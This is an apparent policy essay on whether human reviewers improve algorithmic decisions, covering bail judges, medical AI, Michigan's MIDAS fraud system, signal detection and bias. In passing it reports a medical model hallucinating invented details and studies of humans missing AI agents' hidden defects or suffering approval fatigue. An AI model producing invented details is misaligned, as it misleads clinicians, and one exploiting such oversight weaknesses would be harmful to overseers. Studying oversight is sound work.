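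Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and code newer studies, only of generative AI, which produces text or images. By 26 October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), both by margins similar to those in the earlier set. Leaving out unusual experiments shrank the loss to −0.20. The combination did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

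Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so most of the large literature on how AI helps people doesn't show whether people improve the AI's decisions. The pooled studies also vary so much that their average poorly predicts the result at any particular agency, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two analyses of different studies and different kinds of AI reached similar conclusions.

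In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) isolated the effect of letting people override a prediction. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could choose a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the chosen prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

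Participants who could not adjust the model's predictions chose the model 66 percent of the time. The power to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63 percent of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they changed the least accurate ones slightly less often than the rest, and by smaller amounts. The loss is small, and the participants were neither experts nor trained for the task. Still, the experiment shows that a chance to intervene can make people more willing to use software and more confident in the outcome, while making the outcome slightly worse. A legislature that takes public trust in review as a sign of accuracy could be misled.

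### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Experiments with students do not establish how professionals behave when the stakes are real. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with separate risk scores for missing a court date and for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

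A judge who releases few defendants will see little misconduct, even if they choose poorly whom to release. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they had to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had simply followed the scores. They based this estimate on the records of lenient judges, who released almost everyone with a low score. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the lenient judges faced a similar mix of defendants to the others.

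Judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Both estimates have wide margins of error, especially the second. The main result held when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

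The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar years of experience, though they were less likely to be former police officers. Giving every judge the same power to override therefore improves decisions in some courtrooms but worsens them in most.

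Judges are sometimes more accurate than the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of another pretrial risk score, which compared judges alone, judges with the score and the algorithm alone. The score did not measurably improve the accuracy of judges' cash bail decisions, but replacing the judges with the score, or with a large language model, would have made those decisions less accurate. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature on courts and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

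### Studies with recent models

Software has improved a great deal since those bail cases, so by the break-even condition, review should now be harder to justify. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 items, many of them about whether an AI system was being deceptive or about to do something unsafe. For each item, they took the most common answer from three people. People working without help scored 62.5 percent, and a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3 percent.

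People were right and the model wrong on 12.7 percent of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. By the formula, replacing the model's answers with the human ones would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The human answers could still have helped a lot, since someone who always knew which side to believe would have reached 78 percent accuracy. But the rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two answers, mostly by comparing how confident each side was, did no better on average than the more accurate side alone.

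Showing people the model's suggestions did not solve this. When they saw three possible answers from the model, with reasons, they got right only 20.6 percent of the items the model got wrong, down from 36.7 percent. They also made fewer mistakes on the items the model got right, so their overall score barely changed, to 61.7 percent. In the formula's terms, they now repaired about 7 items in every hundred and spoiled about 11. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. The study's design otherwise gave people an advantage, because the researchers picked tasks on which models do badly, which left many errors to repair.

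Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found even less room for improvement in a study of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people. The model scored 68.9 percent, and the people's majority answers scored 49.9 percent. Combining the two according to how confident each was raised the score to 69.3 percent. People were right when the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of items.

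Those participants were recruited through an online platform, so doctors deciding on treatment are a better guide to expert review. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician worked on some cases without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Their plans were better with AI than without it, but scored below those produced by the leading models alone.

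The physicians left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of them to their own ideas, the plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. As in the study by Shi and colleagues, the human and the AI each produced good ideas that the other missed, but the team failed to combine them.

Some recent human-AI teams are more accurate than either the person or the model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which covers older models, GPT-4o alone answered 71 percent of questions correctly, more than the average person did, and people working with GPT-4o did better still. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39 percent, raised people's accuracy by an average of 16 points. These people worked on the questions together with the model, whereas an official who accepts or rejects a fraud flag that the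 software has already produced has much less opportunity to use the software's abilities.

Pooling separate judgements can also make decisions more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. But the members of such a group don't review each other's diagnoses. The benefits agency could use this method only if officials decided claims before seeing the software's flag, which would use up most of the time the software saves.

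### When the reviewer knows more than the software

The participants in Zurich saw the same nine facts as the statistical model, so they had no extra information to correct it with. The case for review is strongest when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, because the reviewer then remains useful however well the software handles its own data.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and Li, 2023) presents a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. In a hospital, the test compares patients who are alike in everything the hospital recorded. If doctors treat them differently, and the differences match how the patients later fare, the doctors must be using something outside the record, perhaps a conversation at the bedside. The researchers applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors' decisions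 to admit or discharge them appeared to draw on information that a standard screening algorithm did not have.

Such knowledge can be useful even if the doctors are less accurate than the algorithm on average. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found that algorithms often outperformed people overall, but human judgement improved predictions for particular groups of cases, which the researchers could identify in advance. An agency that tested only whether its officials beat its software across all claims would miss this. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) proposes testing instead whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm that an organisation could realistically use.

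In the bail study, extra information seems to have helped some judges and misled others. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the facts that the first algorithm had used. The successful judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so these judges were probably getting something useful from facts the algorithms didn't have. The unsuccessful judges' decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that such facts misled them. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the unsuccessful judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The unsuccessful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

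Extra information improves accuracy only if it predicts the outcome and the reviewer gives it the right weight. The reason the software lacks it also matters. The judges in that city usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that contained much of what the algorithm ignored. A better algorithm might have used that information. At the benefits agency, a letter showing that a deposit was a loan may already be in the file, where improved software could read it. But the software can't use what a claimant explains for the first time on the telephone, so an official who makes such calls has a more lasting advantage than one who rereads the file.

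### When there is no agreed right answer

All of these figures depend on somebody having settled which answers were right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a successful team by the errors of the person, the software and the team, and these errors can't be calculated without "ground truths" in the data to measure them against.

Bail decisions are unusually easy to check for accuracy because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and court records show who missed a hearing or was arrested again. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing differs because judges may pursue several aims at once, and an algorithm typically predicts outcomes relevant to only some of them. A judge who gives a lighter sentence than a risk score suggests, because prison would break up a family, has not necessarily made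 a wrong prediction.

Medical studies often rely on experts to decide which answers are correct. In the study of physicians with GPT-5.4, three doctors rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and their ratings of appropriate or inappropriate actions nearly always fell within two points of each other. Accuracy in that study therefore means agreement with a panel drawn largely from academic hospitals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of harm are subjective. A family doctor who departed from the panel's view for a good local reason would score lower.

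The benefits agency faces both kinds of question. Whether a claimant had undeclared wages is a matter of fact, though if the agency wrongly refuses an honest claimant who does not appeal, it may never learn of the mistake. Whether a claimant made "reasonable efforts" to find work is partly a matter of judgement. If the agency treats its officials' decisions on that point as correct, it will count every override as a correction, and review cannot appear to reduce accuracy. If it instead treats the past decisions used to train the software as correct, an official who reads the rule more generously will appear to be introducing errors.

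The agency could instead have a second official decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the first decision. That would measure how often officials agree, but they could agree because both misread the rule in the same way. Until the legislature or a court defines "reasonable effort", nobody can calculate whether review makes these decisions more accurate.

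## Can a reviewer catch the errors in individual cases?

A legislature may want human review even if it doesn't improve overall accuracy, because it gives an honest claimant flagged as dishonest by the software a chance to clear their name. This chance depends on how many wrong outputs reviewers find, but how many correct ones they overturn still matters to everyone else.

### What happened in Michigan

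The error rates reported for Michigan's MIDAS system, 93 percent without a reviewer and 44 percent with one, come from the state's own checks rather than an outside audit. The 93 percent figure is out of date. The Associated Press (2017) reported it in January 2017, when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that it started and then referred to an investigator.

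The gap between 85 and 44 percent is still large, but the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), staff-handled cases also involved contact with the claimant, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the investigators' judgement and how much from what claimants told them. The review left out people who had appealed.

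Both percentages count only people who were penalized, so they leave out everyone an investigator cleared. Suppose that 85 percent of the flags sent to investigators were wrong, as in the computer-only cases. To bring that down to 44 percent, the investigators would have had to clear at least 86 percent of the wrong flags, even if they never cleared a real fraud. They are unlikely to have done that well, so the flags they received were probably more accurate to begin with. Either way, involving an investigator did not reliably prevent wrong findings of fraud.

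The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), an interim report, gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among the staff-handled cases. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost their job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who applied the agency's averaging rule would have repeated the error and confirmed the accusation, however carefully they read the file.

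A reversal did not always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency dropped the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. In most reversals overall, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Still, Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt because of the accusations. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

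### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

To catch errors, a reviewer must be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones and be ready to object. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight.

Imagine that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some correct flags look odd and some wrong ones look convincing. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. If both ranges follow bell curves of the same width, then:

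**sensitivity = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of correct outputs overturned)**

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 40 percent becomes −0.25 and 5 percent becomes −1.64. A reviewer at the benefits agency who catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of correct outputs therefore has a sensitivity of about 1.39, compared with zero for a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin.

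If a scandal makes this reviewer more suspicious but they get no new information, their sensitivity stays at 1.39 and only their criterion moves. The table compares the results for 10,000 claims, 1,000 of which the software gets wrong, with case counts rounded to the nearest ten.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Sensitivity | Cases repaired | Cases spoiled | Errors after review |
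|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| More suspicious | 58% | 11.7% | 1.39 | 580 | 1,050 | 1,470 |
| More reluctant | 19% | 1.1% | 1.39 | 190 | 100 | 910 |
| Better informed | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 800 | 450 | 650 |

The more suspicious reviewer catches 180 more errors than before, but is also more suspicious of the 9,000 correct outputs and now spoils about 470 more cases than they repair. An agency that counted only errors caught would mistake this for progress. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes this point about tests. It recommends that tests include true but surprising statements among the errors, and that people lose marks for changing them.

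The same paper gives a rule for the best criterion. The reviewer should object only if the signs in the file are at least a certain number of times more likely to appear with a wrong output than with a correct one. That number is the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake when the output is correct to what is at stake when it is wrong. The benefits agency has nine correct outputs for every wrong one, so the number is nine if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A reviewer who follows the rule there is the reluctant reviewer in the third row.

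If the legislature considers it three times as bad to leave an error standing as to overturn a correct output, the number falls to three. The same reviewer should then catch about 46 percent of errors and overturn about 7 percent of correct outputs. How suspicious a reviewer should be therefore depends partly on a value judgement, which a statute could state. A statute cannot raise reviewers' sensitivity just by telling them to be vigilant. They need better information, more skill or more time.

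Seeing a machine's recommendation can change how much evidence people need before saying yes, without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ measurably between the groups. But people who saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, while those who only explored the evidence did not.

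People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result may not hold for trained investigators. If it does, officials who see fraud flags all day could come to accept weaker evidence of fraud while their overall accuracy looked unchanged.

### Why reviewers miss errors

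Automation bias can cause even a skilled reviewer to miss errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of the effect in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

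| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop from about 80 percent overstates the harm the suggestions did, because that score already includes the help of correct suggestions. A fairer baseline would be the radiologists' accuracy on the same images without suggestions.

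*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this widely cited figure is a share of errors rather than of scans, it doesn't show how often the clinicians followed a wrong output, or whether they made more errors with the AI than without it.

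Automation bias is hard to prove in a single case. An official who agrees with a wrong flag may have deferred to the software, or may have read the file independently and made the same mistake. Proof is even harder when people dispute the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove it.

Even a reviewer who never defers to the software can easily miss rare errors. By the rule for the best criterion, if the software were wrong on only 1 percent of claims, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.39 would do best by objecting so rarely that they caught fewer than one in 100 of its errors. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may therefore be responding sensibly to good software, though for a wrongly accused claimant the result is the same as rubber-stamping.

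Experiments seldom make errors this rare, because researchers need enough errors to measure. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a nudge against automation bias, in which three of the six cases each doctor saw came with deliberately wrong advice. Doctors who see errors in half their cases have far more reason to stay alert than officials who see one in every hundred.

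People struggle to stay alert when little happens. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Constant requests for approval can have a similar effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep authorising an AI agent's next step stop paying attention to what they authorise.

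Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The specialists had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses, but the workshops did not measure whether this caught more errors.

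Doctors at the insurer Cigna had far less time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At that rate, rejecting 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could have had almost no ability to tell a wrong rejection from a right one. Telling them to object more often would not have helped, because they would have had to choose almost at random. At Cigna's pace, the benefits agency could process all 10,000 claims in under three and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the claims would keep one official busy for roughly a year. A legislature that requires individual review but doesn't fund that year of work is likely to get reviews closer to Cigna's.

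A slower problem is that people lose skills they don't practise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that newcomers may never acquire them. Much of its evidence on AI agents is self-reported, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is clearer that skill matters, and a study of people who supervise a coding agent supports this.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a many-step task by itself, so its supervisor has to judge work that they did not do and may not have watched. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the check but contained a defect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only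 basic functions.

Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses with a usable rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so a supervisor's confidence would have given little warning of a missed defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

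Successful participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed the defect. Some of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. But successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which would fit with stopping to read and think.

Participants seemed to check more carefully after seeing the agent fail, but not for long. They caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Participants also caught 28 percent of defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had fared. Their average confidence barely changed. Feedback on real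 outcomes may therefore improve checking, but officials don't get that feedback if they never learn which of their approvals were wrong.

The study does not show whether these supervisors would improve an agent's work overall, because it measured how many defects they fixed but not how often they damaged correct code. Hidden defects were also far more common than they would be in a good agent's work.

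Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides checking an agent's finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it run. These methods can prevent errors rather than leave someone to spot them later. They also have weaknesses, since some developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

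### When reviewers do catch errors

Evidence from real decisions is sometimes more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and nobody told the staff. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff followed mistaken scores less often than correct ones, even when departing from the score required a supervisor's approval.

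These were trained workers making real decisions, and no researcher had planted the errors or warned them to expect any. They were clearly not rubber-stamping the scores. They also had other information, including what the caller had just told them. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was above zero.

A "mistaken" score here was one that differed from what the algorithm should have produced, not one that later events proved wrong. Staff who followed mistaken scores less often may still have followed many of them, and may have overridden enough correct scores to cancel the benefit. Still, they limited the damage from a fault that the hotline's operators had not yet noticed, which a fully automated hotline could not have done.

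Doctors have also caught many of a recent AI model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5 percent of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of the hallucinations, and assessments made with this oversight contained fewer errors overall. The trial did not test the model alone, so it doesn't show whether the cardiologists' review improved on the model's own decisions.

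Some of these hallucinations would have been fairly easy to spot. One response mentioned a heart abnormality that was not in the scan report, so a cardiologist could find the error by comparing the two. The cardiologists could also question AMIE, which corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. The benefits official who receives only a fraud flag has no such opportunity. If the official can see which deposit triggered the flag, they can at least check that deposit against the bank statement, though this doesn't settle whether explanations help reviewers in general.

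### Facts that the software lacks

Situational correction is the strongest form of error correction because it does not require the reviewer to be better than the software at the software's own task. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a doctor knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions, a relevant fact missing from the program's data. The doctor can adjust the risk estimate or choose a different treatment, even though a better statistician would find no mistake in the estimate. The same is true of a doctor in a clinic without a blood supply.

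Such a fact helps the reviewer tell wrong outputs from right ones, instead of just making them more suspicious. It also gives them a reason to disagree that doesn't depend on doubting the software in general, which should make automation bias easier to resist.

Suppose an official at the benefits agency overrides the software only when a claimant produces a specific fact that it lacked, such as proof that a deposit was a loan. The official corrects 150 of the 1,000 errors this way and introduces 18 new ones by believing false explanations. This official catches only 15 percent of the errors, while the original reviewer caught 40 percent. But the agency ends up with 868 errors instead of 1,050, because the official leaves almost all of the correct outputs alone.

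Michigan's experience suggests that such facts are common. In 15 percent of the reversals the agency had analysed by May 2017, staff had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file. The agency also noted that appeals often bring out facts it did not have before. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the decisions before them. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so that rate is a poor guide to decisions in general, but it does suggest that hearing from the person concerned is valuable.

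A reviewer can use such a fact only if they learn of it. The doctor must ask about transfusions or find the patient's refusal in the notes. A benefits official who sees only the data that the software used has no more information than the software had, whatever authority the law gives them to override it. The official needs to contact the claimant before the refusal of benefits takes effect, in a way that the claimant will notice, unlike the questionnaires that MIDAS sent.

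Reviewers can also tailor decisions too much to individual cases. Crootof and colleagues point out that everyone's circumstances differ in some way, and that this alone doesn't justify setting aside a sound general rule. If reviewers adjust most outputs, similar cases are no longer treated alike, and the agency loses the speed and accuracy of good software. The bail judges who gave too much weight to what they learned outside the risk score made this mistake. A useful test is whether the reviewer can name the missing fact and say why it changes the answer. An explanation such as "the deposit was a loan, and loans don't count as income" passes this test, but "this claimant seems honest" doesn't.

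## Can a reviewer correct bias?

A reviewer can correct every wrong output they find and still leave one group treated worse than another, because bias is a pattern across many cases. Suppose the benefits agency's claimants belong to two groups, A and B, which file 5,000 claims each. The software wrongly flags 600 honest claims, 200 from group A and 400 from group B. A reviewer who clears half the wrong flags in each group leaves 100 in group A and 200 in group B. The gap has halved, but group B still has twice as many wrong flags as group A.

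| Wrong flags that the reviewer clears | Left in group A | Left in group B | Total left | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 600 | 2 to 1 |
| Half in each group | 100 | 200 | 300 | 2 to 1 |
| Half in A, a quarter in B | 100 | 300 | 400 | 3 to 1 |
| None in A, half in B | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1 to 1 |
| Half in A, three-quarters in B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 to 1 |

A reviewer who clears half of the wrong flags in group A and a quarter in group B makes the ratio between the groups worse, even though every override is correct. The harm comes from the wrong flags this reviewer does not clear. A reviewer who clears none in A and half in B also leaves 400 wrong flags in total and removes the gap, but does nothing for honest claimants in group A. An agency that counts only errors could not distinguish between these two reviewers.

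### What a single file cannot show

An official who opens a file from group B can find out whether that claimant had undeclared income. The file doesn't show how often the software wrongly flags other people in the group, and the official's memory of past files is an unreliable guide. Of the 600 wrong flags, 400 are in group B and 200 are in the other group, so about 13 of every 20 wrongly flagged claims should come from group B. If the software treated both groups alike, 13 or more of 20 would still come from group B about 13 percent of the time. A split of 400 to 200 would almost never happen by chance, but no single official sees all 600 claims.

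Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found that people struggle to judge a system's fairness from a small number of cases. Participants used a risk score on 25 criminal defendants, then rated its fairness. Their ratings had no measurable relationship to the difference between the score's false alarm rates for the Black and white defendants they had seen.

People also disagree about which pattern counts as bias. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues list several competing measures in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). Under demographic parity, software must flag the same share of each group. Under equalized opportunity, it must flag the same share of the real cases in each group. Suppose the benefits software flags 700 people in each of two equal-sized groups, and 500 of the flags are correct in group A but only 300 in group B. The software satisfies demographic parity, but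 it wrongly flags twice as many people in group B as in group A. Both measures compare rates between groups, so a reviewer can't apply either to a single file.

### Where a gap comes from

Even an official who knew about the gap would need to know its cause, which might be faulty data. If the software matches a claimant to the wages of someone with a similar name, a reviewer can notice the mistake and clear the flag. If these mix-ups are more common among group B's names, clearing each flag helps that claimant but doesn't fix the matching method.

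Data can also mislead when every entry is true. An agency that has investigated group B more often than group A will have recorded more fraud in group B, even if both groups cheat equally. Software trained on those records would rate people in group B as more likely to cheat, and a reviewer would find nothing false in the file.

A badly chosen target causes a different problem. The software might predict which claimants the agency will overpay, but the agency treats the prediction as a sign of fraud. If people in group B more often work irregular hours, they may be overpaid more often through honest mistakes. A reviewer who checks only whether there was an overpayment will confirm the accusation. Michigan's agency likewise treated many honest overpayments as fraud.

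Finally, the reviewer may create the gap by overriding selectively, for example by believing the explanations of people in group A more readily. Better data or a better target would not remove that gap.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would resist a system that they knew to be discriminatory. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

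The researchers then built models to predict who would do well. Their "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Their "fair" models left both out. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided without AI, a third saw a fair model's grades and a third saw a generic model's. The researchers told those with AI which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

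The warning made no measurable difference, as participants followed the generic model's grades as readily as the fair model's. Participants who decided without AI favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model still favoured Germans but not women. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

Automation bias does not explain this well, because participants followed both kinds of model only loosely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Their own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same extent whether they had either kind of AI or no AI at all. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

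The experiment had no condition in which the AI decided alone, but people followed the generic model so loosely that they probably weakened its preference for men, though not enough to prevent discrimination against women. The researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed. The generic models were right about 92 percent of the time on the researchers' data and the fair ones about 85 percent, so participants could earn more by following the discriminatory advice. Both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on fresh data. Employers can create the same pressure. In interviews afterwards, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

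### Risk scores in the hands of the public and of judges

Green and Chen's experiment shows how people can introduce a racial gap even when they use a score that leaves out race. In June 2018, the researchers asked 554 people on an online work platform to estimate how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants saw the age, alleged offence and record that the score used for each defendant, and also the defendant's race and gender, which the score left out. Only some participants saw the score, so the researchers could measure how much it changed people's estimates.

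When the score was higher than the average unaided estimate, participants moved 68 percent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 percent of the way for white ones. The score's influence was therefore about 26 percent stronger for Black defendants, though with a wide margin of error. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference to its influence. Participants also set their estimates above the score for 30 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white ones.

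Part of this gap came from double-counting. Participants gave extra weight to past arrests and convictions, which the score already reflected and which were more common among the Black defendants. Once Green and Chen controlled for such facts, race itself did not measurably affect how far participants departed from the score. A reviewer can therefore widen a racial gap without giving race any weight, by penalising defendants again for something already counted in the score.

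The score still helped defendants of both races. Showing it to participants lowered the false alarm rate from 17.7 to 14.8 percent, and Black and white defendants received a similar proportion of the improvement that following the score exactly would have produced. But among participants who saw the score, the false alarm rate was 18.3 percent for Black defendants and 9.0 percent for white ones. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), the same researchers tested several ways of presenting a score and found biased interactions with all of them.

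Those participants had no legal training, but evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges can widen gaps too. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025), the state has used a formal risk assessment for defendants since 1976 and later added bail recommendations. This let Alex Albright, an economist at the bank, study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a new prediction. Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

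One reason was that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. Such differences can produce a gap between groups even when each decision-maker is even-handed. Suppose one office of the benefits agency handles only group A and clears half of its wrong flags, while a second office handles only group B and clears a quarter. No official has treated two claimants differently because of their group, but 100 wrong flags remain in group A and 300 in group B.

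Albright also argues that an algorithm's recommendation changes a judge's incentives, because a visible mistake harms the judge less if the judge followed the recommendation. This gives a reviewer a reason to accept the software's output whether or not it is fair.

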